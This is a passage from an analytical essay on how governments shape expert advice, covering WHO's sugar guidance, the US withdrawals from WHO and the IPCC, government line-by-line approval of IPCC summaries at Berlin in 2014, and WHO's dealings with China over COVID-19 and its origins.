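WHO then began turning the report into a global strategy on diet, which did need its member states' agreement. In January 2004 William Steiger, an official at the US Department of Health and Human Services, sent WHO a formal response that challenged the science behind the expert report, and the letter soon leaked. Also in January, according to *Out of the box* (2004), a column in the journal Public Health Nutrition, the sugar industry was trying to block the strategy and make WHO repudiate the report. WHO did not repudiate it, but the strategy that member states adopted in May 2004 advised people only to limit free sugars, without the 10% figure.

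A 2015 WHO guideline repeated the figure, with a strong recommendation to keep free sugars below 10% of energy intake. It added a conditional recommendation, based on weaker evidence, to go below 5%.

Governments' unwillingness to accept the number explains its absence in 2004 better than the evidence does, since WHO's experts had supported it in 1990 and 2003 and did so again in 2015. It's harder to say how much the threat to WHO's funding contributed, because Washington had also made scientific arguments and countries that export sugar had their own reasons to object. A strategy also recommends policy, so governments could properly consider its economic effects. The Sugar Association is not a government, and in its letter it was trying to bring about state pressure but could only ask Congress to act.

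The case does show how much depended on where governments had a vote. The experts' limit stayed in the report they controlled but was left out of the document that governments voted on. Anyone who read the expert report could still find the limit, but a health minister looking for a target that other governments had endorsed could not.

### When a member leaves

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, a year after President Trump announced it. HHS's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) gave three reasons: WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform, and its inability to show independence from pressure by other governments, which HHS called the "inappropriate political influence of WHO member states".

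Some of the supporting claims were weak. US health officials said that WHO had promoted lockdowns during the pandemic. The fact-checking article *WHO Didn't Recommend Lockdowns, Contrary to Health Officials' Suggestions* found that WHO had neither recommended nor opposed them, although a WHO mission had praised China's response in early 2020. This doesn't settle the separate, more serious complaint that WHO was too deferential to China.

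During the one-year notice period, the US stopped funding WHO and withdrew all its personnel, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). It now deals with WHO only as needed to complete the exit. The two sides disagree about whether the exit is complete. WHO says the US must pay its debt first. RNZ (2026) reported that US law required one year's notice and payment of all outstanding dues, but a State Department official denied that payment had to come before withdrawal. Estimates of the debt also vary. Firstpost (2026) cites figures of about $260 million from Bloomberg and Reuters and more than $130 million from the Associated Press. WHO has planned to cut its workforce by a quarter, according to the business site domain-b in *US Formally Exits World Health Organization* (2026).

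The US also quit the IPCC in January 2026. Reuters describes the US as the panel's biggest funder, and Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reports that the withdrawal had put the panel's budget under "significant pressure" by March. A country's citizens can still serve after its government leaves, as an American, Ko Barrett, did as the IPCC's interim secretary that autumn. A government can also distance itself from unwelcome advice without leaving an organisation, as the US did when it declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

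These exits are arguably a relief for the scientists. A government that has left can no longer vote on the chair, hold up the budget or object to a sentence in the summary. It can also no longer threaten to leave, although it can still offer to return on conditions. If the body decides by consensus, one fewer government can block a decision.

An exit may make every later threat to leave more believable. Suppose a member that pays 10% of a body's budget threatens to leave over a warning. If staff think there is a 5% chance that it will follow through, ignoring the threat carries an expected loss of 0.5% of the budget. Now suppose another member, which paid 20%, leaves and nobody replaces its money. The first member's payments now make up 12.5% of the remaining budget. If it repeats the same threat and staff raise their estimate to 30%, the expected loss is 3.75% of that budget, a share more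 than seven times as large.

This calculation holds only if softening the warning would keep the member from leaving. If a government will leave whatever the experts write, they gain nothing by giving in and may as well publish. The lesson staff draw from the US exits therefore depends on why they think the US left. If they believe that better-received advice on COVID-19 would have kept it in WHO, they have reason to be cautious. If they think the administration objected to such organisations in general, they can infer little from its departure about how a different government would react to a particular finding. The US complaint that WHO failed to reform fits the first explanation, since it implies that concessions might have helped, but governments also give such reasons for decisions they have already made.

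The IPCC's experience since January 2026 gives some support to the less comfortable view. The US exit didn't end the dispute over the timetable, and two months later Saudi Arabia was linking that dispute to the budget, which was already fragile after the loss of US money. However, the deadlock began in 2024, so the exit can't have caused it, and governments eventually approved the budget without settling the dates. For WHO, the evidence so far concerns money and staff, and none of it shows that another member has used the threat of leaving to change a piece of advice.

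## Government approval of the text, line by line

Governments influence an IPCC report most directly in its final week, when their delegates go through the Summary for Policymakers sentence by sentence. Far more people read the summary than the chapters behind it. The 2014 report on mitigation, for example, had more than 2,000 pages and a 33-page summary.

### How governments approve a sentence

By that week, governments have already approved the report's outline and commented on its drafts. De Pryck's *Governmental Approval* describes the process, drawing on published research, participants' accounts and first-hand observation of IPCC sessions between 2014 and 2022. IPCC authors use the comments to predict which statements governments will dispute, and check that the literature supports each one. This may lead them to censor themselves, though some keep a contested statement and prepare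 to argue for it. Nationality may also matter at this stage. *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* (Crippa and Bayer, 2026) argues that ties between governments and authors from the same country can bias a report.

The authors then take a revised draft to a session that usually lasts a week. They sit on a podium facing the delegates, who follow the edits as tracked changes. The chair opens each sentence for discussion, and the session approves it if nobody objects. If a few delegations object, they meet the authors in a "huddle", often at the back of the room or in a corridor. If many object, the chair sets up a contact group, a formal side meeting led by one delegate from a developed country and one from a developing country. A contact group can last for days, and it sends any wording it agrees on back to the full session.

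If all this fails, the session can record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes, or it can delete the sentence. Delegates rarely want their countries named as dissenters in the summary, so they prefer the minutes.

Much of the argument is about how outsiders might use a phrase. De Pryck uses the term "weighting", borrowed from Hannah Hughes and Alice Vadrot, for the way delegates test what a word could mean to different audiences. In 2014, for instance, some countries worried that calling climate change a "global commons problem" might have consequences in international law. The session moved the phrase to a footnote explaining that it had no specific legal implications, which left less room for legal dispute without taking any information away from readers.

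The summary has to be consistent with the chapters, and the authors can resist changes that are not. According to De Pryck, the panel would face severe criticism if it altered a statement without the authors' consent. A government therefore can't insert a finding that the chapters don't support, but it can make the summary incomplete by withholding approval until a well-supported finding is removed.

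Authors have some bargaining power. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the fifth assessment, recalled that delegates nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice from its final synthesis. After the authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day.

After governments approve the summary, they "accept" the full report without editing its text, though they can put reservations on record.

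### The Berlin session of April 2014

Delegates from 107 countries met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve the IPCC's summary on mitigation. Their governments were also preparing for the talks that produced the Paris Agreement the following year, so a sentence about whose emissions were growing could affect what each government would have to promise. The IPCC admits the reporting service Earth Negotiations Bulletin to its sessions, and the Bulletin's *Summary report, 7–12 April 2014* (2014) records many of the exchanges.

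In one dispute, the draft attributed 80% of the growth in greenhouse gas emissions between 2000 and 2010 to burning fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia, supported by Venezuela, Egypt, Qatar and others, wanted the sentence to cover 1970 to 2010 instead, and noted that the share would then be lower. It also proposed removing the words "fossil fuels". Rajendra Pachauri, then the panel's chair, warned that suppressing facts would be a "dereliction of the IPCC's responsibility". The delegates approved a sentence that covers both periods and puts the contribution of fossil fuels and industrial processes at about 78% since 1970, close to the draft's 80%, with a similar share after 2000.

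Delegates cut more from a sentence on fossil fuel subsidies. In the draft, the authors reported that economic models projected "significant" cuts in emissions if all countries removed these subsidies, and that society would gain overall. Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Egypt and Venezuela wanted to delete the sentence, while Germany, the UK and several others defended it. The approved version left out the word "significant" and the gain to society. Delegates also dropped a footnote with the projected cuts, which the authors accepted because the numbers were not very high. Someone who reads only the summary learns that ending subsidies could reduce emissions, but not by how much or whether society would gain overall.

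A dispute over how to group countries ended with the disputed material being deleted. IPCC authors had sorted countries into the World Bank's four income groups and plotted each group's emissions. *IPCC authors discuss how science meets politics* (Pidcock, 2014) explains that this was sensitive because emissions from industrialised countries had begun to level off in the previous decade, while those from upper-middle-income countries had grown rapidly. Emerging economies could expect other governments to cite this when asking them to do more.

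Several developing countries opposed grouping countries by income in a contact group that met over three days. They argued that grouping by income leaves out history and other national circumstances, that using income at one date biases the results, and that the World Bank's categories are irrelevant to climate change. The authors replied that income was the most important single determinant of emissions among the indicators they had assessed, and that the alternatives would hide the poorest countries, whose emissions remain low.

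These were arguments about evidence, and the objectors were right that a country's income today is a poor guide to what it emitted in the last century. But they also rejected a footnote explaining that the categories had no meaning outside the IPCC, and then a revised proposal that removed the word "income" almost everywhere but kept much the same groups. The session deleted three figures and part of a fourth, along with the accompanying text. One of the deleted figures grouped countries by region rather than income.

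Other delegations then asked that the summary at least keep its references to the chapters containing this material. China, India, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Egypt opposed this too, and the references were removed. The case for calling it pressure is strongest here, because doubts about a method might justify leaving a figure out, but they don't explain why readers shouldn't be told where to find it.

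Developing countries were on both sides of the dispute. Mexico, Madagascar and Saint Lucia joined the US, the UK and the EU in expressing concern about the deletions. At the end of the session Saudi Arabia, supported by India, Egypt, Venezuela and others, recorded its "substantial disagreement" with the income groups, which are still in the chapters.

Delegates also cut most of the section on international cooperation in a single night. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had led the underlying chapter with Zou Ji, describes the session in *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014). Delegates reached the section at about 10 pm on the last Friday and would not discuss it in plenary, so the co-chairs gave a contact group two hours to find acceptable wording. Several of the group's members, perhaps most, identified themselves as negotiators in the UN climate talks. Stavins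 called this an "irreconcilable conflict of interest", because they were being asked to approve a critical assessment of agreements they were negotiating. The group removed almost 75% of the text, in some cases because one or two countries objected to an example or a sentence.

A mailing-list post by RWL compares the draft with the version governments approved. In the draft, the authors concluded that the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, "has had limited effects on global emissions" because some countries never ratified it, some missed their commitments, and it covered only part of the world economy. In the approved version, the treaty "offers lessons" on participation, implementation and environmental effectiveness, among other things, but readers can't tell what the lessons are or whether the treaty worked.

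The three co-chairs defended the result in their reply to Stavins, the IPCC's *Thoughts on the Government Approval Process for SPM.5.2 (International Cooperation)* (2014). They pointed out that the authors had also agreed to the approved text and that the chapters were unaffected. The authors' agreement is good evidence that they thought nothing in the section was false, but weaker evidence that they thought it adequate, because by one in the morning the alternative may have been no section.

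### How much governments usually change

Berlin was an unusually bad week. *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the final text of all eight summaries from the fourth and fifth assessments, published between 2007 and 2014, with the drafts that governments received for written comment. Every summary grew by between 17% and 53%, not counting words in figures and tables.

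Some summaries lost a lot of text even though they grew overall. The 2007 summary on impacts lost 47 words for every 100 it gained, and the 2014 mitigation summary lost 33. In the other six summaries, the figure was between 7 and 17. The mitigation summary still ended 27% longer than its draft, so readers cannot tell from its total length how much was cut in Berlin.

Mach and colleagues also catalogued all 886 changes to the 2014 summary on impacts, counting each at the smallest practical scale. The authors had made 598 of these before the session, in response to written comments, and the other 288 came during it. Mach assigned each change two of 11 possible purposes, such as clarity, scientific rigour or policy relevance, and Freeman checked the results. Clarity accounted for 20% of the purposes assigned to changes made before the session and 13% for those made during it, while rigour fell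 from 18% to 10%. Policy relevance rose from 6% to 15%, and adding examples or otherwise making the text more comprehensive rose from 8% to 15%.

This suggests that most government input in that session was ordinary editing of the kind authors ask for, but the method could hardly have shown otherwise, because none of the 11 categories was for changes that protect a government's interests. If a delegate weakened a finding, the change would have gone under a neutral heading such as "emphasis", "balance" or "degree of qualification". One of the researchers, Chris Field, had also co-chaired the working group that produced this summary, and he told Inside Climate News for *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* that the approval process was "a little jewel". Gabriel Chan, who worked on the mitigation report, told the same outlet that the study matched his experience but did not test how well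 the summaries represent the full reports.

The study's word counts for politically sensitive passages in the fifth assessment are more revealing.

| Passage | Words in draft | Words approved | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature increase | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| The so-called "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Cumulative emissions | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Transformation of society in response to climate change | 163 | 153 | −6% |
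| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| Box on the UN climate convention's objective (impacts summary) | 445 | 593 | +33% |
| Approaches to mitigation, including ethics | 911 | 1,027 | +13% |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Box on the UN climate convention's objective (synthesis summary) | 156 | 0 | −100% |

Most of the sensitive passages got longer, usually after long discussion. The one on cumulative emissions was among the most controversial. It implied that the world has a fixed "carbon budget", the total carbon dioxide it can emit before passing a given temperature. *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea entered the IPCC's work, reports that China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference and that the session reportedly approved it last. The IPCC chapter's authors had heard rumours of resistance and prepared their chapter for it. This may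 partly explain why the passage survived, though it also described a physical relationship rather than judging governments' own agreements.

The 66% cut to the section on international cooperation differs from Stavins's figure of almost 75% because the two are measured from different drafts. Mach and colleagues started from the 677-word version that governments had received for written comment. Stavins started from the version that the authors finished on the first morning in Berlin, after months of further revision. That version, as reproduced in RWL's post, has roughly 850 words, and cutting it to 233 removes about 73%. The authors had apparently expanded the section in response to governments' comments before delegates removed most of it.

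### Whether governments' approval is worth what it costs

Three articles in the journal Science that July drew different lessons from Berlin. In one, according to Pidcock, David Victor and colleagues complained that a few countries can block findings that many scientists have agreed are robust after years of work and review. Victor, an expert in international relations, told National Geographic (2014) that bodies that need consensus are "very bad at handling politically difficult topics" and he saw no way to fix this. He thought the public should look more to assessments by individual governments and organisations.

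Ottmar Edenhofer, one of the three co-chairs, took a more favourable view in an article with Jan Minx, who headed the report's technical support unit. They argued that the summary remained credible because the authors' involvement had kept it consistent with the chapters. The editors of Science had asked whether it was now a summary *by* policymakers. Edenhofer said it was not, but he would have liked wider agreement on the evaluation of past climate policies, according to PIK's *IPCC Co-Chair calls for re-thinking of policy assessments*.

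In *Political implications of data presentation*, Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha (2014) defended government approval itself, arguing that it gives governments some ownership of the summary. They argued that if the IPCC insulated its authors from governments, the summary would probably matter less to policy, and the panel would lose what distinguishes its work from other technical reports. They wanted scientists and governments to talk more, and earlier.

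Victor and Dubash agree on most of what happened in Berlin but differ over how much governments' agreement is worth. The evidence on this is mixed. Even Stavins, in a follow-up, Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*, called it "hardly trivial" that the world's governments had unanimously agreed that climate change is real, dangerous and caused by human activity. De Pryck notes that campaigners now cite approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits.

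A government can still distance itself from a report after approving it. After the session that approved the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C of warming, the US had a statement added to the minutes saying that its approval did not mean it endorsed all the findings. At the UN climate conference that followed, the US, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia opposed "welcoming" the report.

Government approval probably adds most to findings that governments might otherwise deny, such as the human cause of warming. It adds least where the report assesses governments' own agreements and policies, because delegates are then approving judgments of their own governments' work. For those subjects, Stavins seems right to have urged the IPCC to direct readers to the Technical Summary and the chapters' own summaries, which governments comment on but do not approve.

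### Whether summaries lean towards caution or alarm

Much of the criticism assumes that governments make summaries too mild. De Pryck cites research on the IPCC's early years that documented many attempts by Saudi Arabia and the United States to delay action by focusing attention on the remaining uncertainties. In Berlin, delegates accepted a Chinese proposal to delete a warning that "higher temperatures cannot be excluded", although a risk assessment should mention such unlikely but severe outcomes.

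Critics made similar complaints about the sixth assessment. The New Republic compared its mitigation report with the 63-page summary and found very little direct language in the summary about the need to phase out coal, oil and gas. In March 2023 governments approved the summary of the assessment's final synthesis report. The authors had taken much of the text, often verbatim, from the assessment's earlier reports, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023), but delegates still had to agree on which messages were most important. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* concluded from the bulletin's account that the US, China and Saudi Arabia, among others, had weakened the message.

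Cases like these can't show which way summaries lean overall, because deleted warnings attract more attention than routine corrections. A recent preprint by Galiani and colleagues attempts a systematic count and finds the opposite of what these cases suggest. According to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, three AI language models compared about 114,000 pairs of matching claims, drawn from all six IPCC assessments and from newspaper coverage of them. For each pair, the models scored how much more or less weight the later text put on the severe end of the earlier text's range, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Between the Technical Summary and the Summary for Policymakers, the average shift was towards severity in every assessment, by 4% to 13% of the maximum.

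A 13% shift is 0.26 points on this scale, which would result if, for example, about a quarter of the claims moved one step towards the severe end and the rest did not move. The shift was in the same direction for all three models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain it, but models trained on similar text may share a tendency to rate summaries as more dramatic. The preprint's data are not yet public, and Pielke, a long-standing critic of the use of extreme climate scenarios, himself calls the findings preliminary.

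Even if the shift is real, governments may not have caused it. The authors choose what to carry over from the Technical Summary before any delegate sees the draft. Suppose their choices raise severity by 20% of the maximum and governments then lower it by 7%. The comparison would show a rise of 13%, although governments had made the text milder. To isolate the governments' effect, researchers would have to compare the severity of the draft sent to governments with that of the approved text, as Mach and colleagues did for length.

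Comparing matched claims also misses any finding that delegates delete altogether, because it has no counterpart in the final summary. The income figures from Berlin would presumably not count. The largest shift towards severity was in the fourth assessment, which also contains the summary with the highest ratio of deleted to added words. Governments could remove a lot of text in one place while the remaining claims became more severe on average.

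The preprint by Galiani and colleagues does not refute an older argument, by Keynyn Brysse and colleagues, that climate scientists tend to err on the side of "least drama", although Pielke believes it does. Brysse and colleagues compared the IPCC's projections with the evidence, whereas Galiani and colleagues compare one IPCC document with another. If the Technical Summary understates the danger, a more severe summary can still understate it.

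The two sets of findings are compatible if summaries emphasize some subjects and play down others. Authors who want a short text to be useful may pick out the most serious physical risks, while delegates remove statements about which countries and fuels are responsible. If so, a reader of an IPCC summary should check the full range behind its most striking numbers, and should not take the absence of statements about national responsibility as evidence that the authors had nothing to report.

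### When governments agree on no summary at all

The UN Environment Programme also submits the summary of its *Global Environment Outlook* to governments for approval, as De Pryck notes. The seventh edition reportedly appeared in December 2025 without an agreed summary.

Governments usually avoid deadlock over an IPCC summary by deleting the text they dispute. In Berlin, governments that could not agree on the income figures removed them and approved nearly everything else. This works only when the disputed parts are a small share of the text. If several governments reject a report's central findings, deleting those findings leaves little worth approving. If the body also cannot settle the dispute by a vote, a government that would prefer no summary can keep refusing to approve one.

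Readers can see when a summary is missing, but the Berlin summary looks complete, and someone who reads only its section on international cooperation cannot tell that two-thirds of the draft is gone. Having no summary is still worse for busy officials, because few ministries will read the full report, and it also means the authors lose governments' endorsement.

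## When the government under assessment controls the evidence

Climate report authors can answer a delegate's objection by pointing to published research. WHO often has no such research in the first weeks of an outbreak, because the patients, virus samples and laboratories are in one country and its government controls access to them.

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries to report events that could threaten other countries, but WHO cannot enforce the regulations. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which conducted an inquiry at the request of WHO's member states, explains in *COVID-19* (2021) that WHO can send experts to a country only with its permission, often after long negotiations. The panel also found that health officials at every level "only see downsides" in drawing attention to an outbreak that might spread.

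WHO therefore has to bargain for access. If it criticises a government publicly, the government may stop answering questions, keep experts out or punish scientists who helped them. If WHO praises the government so that it keeps sharing information, other countries may stop trusting WHO, or may believe the praise and assume they have all the information. Any body that depends on those it assesses for evidence has this problem, including bodies that assess AI companies' products.

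### Public praise and private complaints in January 2020

WHO first learnt of the outbreak in Wuhan from public sources. On 30 December 2019 the city's health commission sent hospitals two urgent notices about unexplained pneumonia. A Chinese business publication reported on one of them the next morning, disease-monitoring services picked up the story, and health officials in Taiwan emailed WHO to ask about it. That afternoon WHO's office in China noticed a public bulletin from Wuhan describing 27 cases. WHO asked for more information on 1 January and for formal verification on 3 January. Chinese officials briefed WHO that day on 44 cases, and WHO alerted all governments on 5 January.

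Information came more slowly after that. In June 2020, the Associated Press (AP) described recordings it had obtained of WHO's internal meetings. FOX 13 Seattle ran the story as *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020), and the Los Angeles Times ran a shorter version as *China delayed releasing coronavirus information for days at start of outbreak* (2020).

One delay was in publishing the virus's genome, which laboratories abroad needed to develop tests. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded it by 2 January, and two other government laboratories by 5 January. But China's National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without authorisation. Commission officials later said they wanted to prevent an accidental release of the virus and have four state laboratories check the results. A Shanghai team led by Zhang Yongzhen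 published the sequence on 11 January, and government laboratories followed a day later. Meanwhile, scientists in Thailand had found a new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan but had no Chinese sequence to compare it with.

WHO publicly thanked China for sharing the genome "immediately" and called its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words". In private, its staff complained. "We're going on very minimal information," the epidemiologist Maria Van Kerkhove said at a meeting in the week of 6 January. Gauden Galea, WHO's top official in China, said China was giving WHO information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television. Michael Ryan, the head of emergencies, wanted to "shift gears" and press China harder. He added that this "would not happen in Congo", where an Ebola outbreak had begun in 2018.

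An earlier AP investigation, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020), found that Chinese leaders waited six days, from 14 to 20 January, before warning the public. More than 3,000 people caught the virus in that time. On 20 January Chinese experts confirmed on national television that it was spreading between people, and a small WHO team arrived in Wuhan the same day.

WHO's highest alert is a "public health emergency of international concern". Its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, decides whether to declare one after consulting an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The affected government can present its views to the committee. The committee met on 22 and 23 January, was divided, and did not recommend declaring an emergency. On 23 January China locked down Wuhan, after reporting 830 cases and 25 deaths. Tedros then travelled to Beijing. When he returned, the committee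 met again and recommended declaring an emergency, which he did on 30 January. By then, 18 other countries had 98 cases in total. Tedros again thanked China and did not mention WHO's earlier frustrations.

The Independent Panel concluded in hindsight that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January. According to Chinese data cited by AP, infections grew 100- to 200-fold between 2 and 30 January. At a steady growth rate, they would have roughly quadrupled in the eight days between the committee's first meeting and the declaration. But an earlier declaration might have achieved little, because most governments did not respond forcefully even after 30 January. The Panel called February 2020 "a lost month". The late release of the genome and the missing patient data may have done more harm than the late declaration, because they delayed tests and made it harder to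 tell how fast the virus was spreading.

WHO's public praise for China's openness also affected how other governments could interpret a lack of evidence. Suppose officials think there is a 70% chance that a new virus spreads between people. They expect an open investigation to find proof within a week in 80% of the cases where it does. If the week passes without proof, they should lower their estimate to about 32%. If the government is withholding so much that investigators would find proof in only 20% of such cases, the estimate should fall only to about 65%. Officials who believed WHO's praise would arrive at 32%, while those who had heard the private meetings would be closer to 65%.

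WHO told countries that the virus might be spreading between people and recommended precautions for health workers. The Panel thought WHO could also have advised countries to assume it was spreading this way until evidence showed otherwise. This advice would have depended less on China's openness because it would have been based on what scientists already knew about respiratory viruses.

### The joint study of the virus's origin

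In May 2020 WHO's member states called for work to identify the source of the virus. WHO and China agreed the terms of a joint study that July, and international experts travelled to Wuhan in early 2021 to work with Chinese researchers and officials. China thus helped set the terms of the inquiry, supplied most of its evidence and helped write its conclusions.

In its report, which WHO published in March 2021, the team called it "extremely unlikely" that the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory and "possible" that it had entered China on imported frozen goods (Fortune, 2021). When the report came out, Tedros said, "I do not believe that this assessment was extensive enough," and added that he expected more timely and complete data in future. The US, Japan, the UK and ten other countries criticised the findings in a joint statement.

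Peter Ben Embarek, who led the international team, described the negotiations in a Danish television documentary that August. He said the Chinese side had at first wanted no mention of a laboratory, but eventually agreed that the report could discuss the subject if it did not recommend specific studies of it. He was less clear about whether China had required the words "extremely unlikely". He said the team had chosen that category in the end, and that it did not mean impossible.

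The study's recommendations fit Ben Embarek's account. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) summarises them as testing stored blood from Wuhan, reviewing about 76,000 medical files again, tracing the animals sold at markets, and surveying people and animals on farms. None of these would have examined the laboratories. If he is right, the condition on further studies may have mattered more than the label "extremely unlikely", because critics could attack the label as soon as they read it, but few readers would notice a missing recommendation.

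### What WHO's advisers asked for and did not receive

Tedros announced the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO) in July 2021. Its 27 experts served in a personal capacity and met 52 times before publishing their assessment on 27 June 2025. They had no access to original raw data from any source.

WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail on the animals sold at markets in Wuhan, and information on research and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. As of its 2025 report, China had shared none of it (WHO, 2025). In March 2026, WHO was still waiting for the details about animals and laboratories, according to ETV Bharat's *WHO Calls On All Nations To Share Evidence* (2026).

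SAGO found that the available evidence best supported an animal origin, either directly from bats or through another species, but it could not establish when, where or how the virus first infected people. It found no evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation of the virus over natural mutation, and nothing new to support the frozen-goods theory. It concluded that it could neither prove nor rule out a laboratory accident without the missing information.

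This claim is weaker than "extremely unlikely" and easier to defend. Giving an accident a low probability implies that investigators looked where evidence of one should have been and found little, but SAGO had not seen the health records of laboratory staff or the documents on safety procedures.

SAGO's preference for an animal origin also depends on which evidence it could get. Scientists can study bats in several countries and analyse published genomes, but they need China's cooperation to check a Wuhan laboratory's records, so the evidence on the two theories would be uneven even if both were equally likely. But China's refusal to share data does not show that a laboratory was responsible. If China had released everything about the markets and kept only the laboratory records secret, readers would have more reason to suspect an accident. It has withheld information relevant to both theories,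 which a government might do simply because either answer would embarrass it.

Other governments have withheld evidence too. SAGO and WHO asked Germany and the United States for information, including the data behind government reports. The Trump administration has officially endorsed the lab-leak theory, but in February 2026 Tedros said that WHO had received no intelligence from Washington despite writing to senior officials months earlier (Africanews, *WHO urges US to share Covid origins findings*, 2026). There may be good reasons to protect intelligence sources, but SAGO cannot test a conclusion without seeing the evidence for it.

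SAGO's members were divided over the report. One resigned two weeks before publication, and three others, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO not to list them as authors. Tedros said some disagreement was "to be expected", according to Global News. These experts may have disagreed with the text, so the withdrawals alone don't show that governments put pressure on them. In a comment in *Nature*, reproduced in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, the other 23 members later repeated that there could be no certainty without more data.

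China's National Health Commission rejected part of the assessment and complained of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals", according to *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The commission also said SAGO had found no new evidence and reached no conclusion contrary to the 2021 study. SAGO agreed with that study that an accident was unproven, but it did not call one extremely unlikely, as the study had.

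### Whether quiet diplomacy worked

The argument for WHO's approach is that openly criticising China would have obtained even less information. In AP's recordings, staff worried that they might lose access or get Chinese scientists into trouble, and AP concluded that WHO praised China to coax out more information, not to help conceal the outbreak. WHO told AP only that it had held "frank and forthright conversations with governments at all levels". Ali Mokdad, a health researcher at the University of Washington, and other outside experts said that confrontation might have left WHO with no information at all. Adam Kamradt-Scott, of the University of Sydney, thought that China could have expelled WHO, but also that Tedros's continued defence of China had damaged the agency's credibility.

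The table shows how some of the main evidence came out.

| Evidence or access | When | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| First news of the outbreak | 31 December 2019 | A press report and a public bulletin from Wuhan |
| Genome | 11 January 2020, nine days after a government laboratory decoded it | A Shanghai team published it ahead of the authorities |
| Official confirmation of spread between people | 20 January 2020 | Chinese experts announced it on television |
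| Entry for WHO staff and outside experts | 20–21 January and 16–24 February 2020; early 2021 | WHO and China agreed each visit |
| Antibody tests on blood donated in Wuhan before 2020 | 2022 | Chinese scientists followed a recommendation of the joint study |
| Genetic data from the Huanan seafood market | Early 2023, about three years after sampling began | Chinese scientists briefly uploaded it and researchers abroad found it |
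| Details of laboratory work and safety in Wuhan | Not received by March 2026 | WHO had asked repeatedly |

Diplomacy did obtain visits. The February 2020 mission brought together 25 Chinese and foreign experts for nine days. It began 17 days after Tedros thanked China at the emergency declaration, so goodwill may have helped. The 2021 team received data on 174 early cases. Chinese scientists later tested 43,850 blood samples from 32,484 donors and found no antibodies to the virus, which is useful evidence against wide circulation in Wuhan before December 2019. However, these were China's own tests, and SAGO did not have the raw data.

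WHO's diplomacy did little to bring out some of the most useful evidence. Zhang's team released the genome before the authorities were ready. Chinese scientists uploaded the market data to GISAID, a database for sharing virus sequences. *WHO, advisors urge China to release all COVID-related data after new research*, published by Inquirer.net, reports that researchers in other countries saw it before access was restricted. Some samples contained both the virus and animal DNA, including high levels from raccoon dogs, according to CIDRAP's *WHO details discussions over newly revealed Wuhan market SARS-CoV-2 sequences*. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* describes this as further evidence that susceptible animals were at the market, but not as proof that they infected people.

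Tedros's public complaints since March 2021 have not persuaded China to supply the laboratory records either, but they did not end all contact. When the market data appeared in 2023, WHO arranged a call between China's disease-control agency and some of the foreign researchers who had found it, then invited Chinese scientists to present their analysis to SAGO. This is imperfect evidence of what confrontation would have done in January 2020, when WHO needed new figures every day and losing access would have hurt it more.

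The evidence supports WHO's discretion better than its praise of China. WHO could have kept its arguments with Chinese officials private without telling other governments that China had shared the genome immediately. It could also have praised the skill of China's scientists, which its experts sincerely admired, while stating that it lacked the patient data to judge how fast the virus was spreading. China might have objected to that too, but the record doesn't show that the extra praise obtained anything a neutral statement would not have.

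Ryan suggested a better argument for pressing China, telling colleagues that WHO could best "protect China" by analysing the data independently. Otherwise, he said, other countries would doubt what they heard about the virus and act on their own. A government that wants to avoid travel bans may benefit from outside scrutiny if the news is better than others fear, but it has a reason to keep the scientists out if the news is worse.

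### What the amended health regulations leave to consent

The pandemic led governments to revise the International Health Regulations. Burci (2026), in *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*, writes that the United States started the process. The amendments, which member states adopted in 2024, took effect in most countries on 19 September 2025.

Each country must now designate a national authority for the regulations, and the amendments create a new category of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", according to the Pacific news service PINA. A clear point of contact may speed up reporting. But the amendments give WHO no new powers, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries. Even when WHO declares an emergency, its recommendations are not binding. In *International Health Regulations amendments*, a statement to the UK Parliament,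 health minister Dalton (2025) says that respect for national sovereignty remains an underlying principle.

The Independent Panel had asked for much more in 2021. It wanted WHO to have explicit authority to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without a government's approval. It also wanted WHO to be able to investigate in any country at short notice, with access to sites and samples, and with standing visas for its experts. Governments did not grant these powers in the amendments, so WHO still needs a country's consent to investigate there.

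The power to investigate would probably have made more difference in January 2020. WHO already had a duty to pass information about the outbreak to other governments quickly, and Galea told colleagues that it could not let China approve the information first. But WHO could not pass on patient data that China had not given it. Even with a right of entry, WHO could not have forced China to open a laboratory, although a refusal would have visibly broken the rules.

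Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but they were still negotiating its system for sharing pathogens in September 2026, according to WHO's *Member States advance negotiations on pathogen access and benefit-sharing* (2026). The system is meant to combine access to pathogens with a share in the benefits that come from them, which could give countries a reason to provide samples quickly. It might have got the genome released sooner, but it would give a government little reason to hand over records that could show its own laboratory was at fault.

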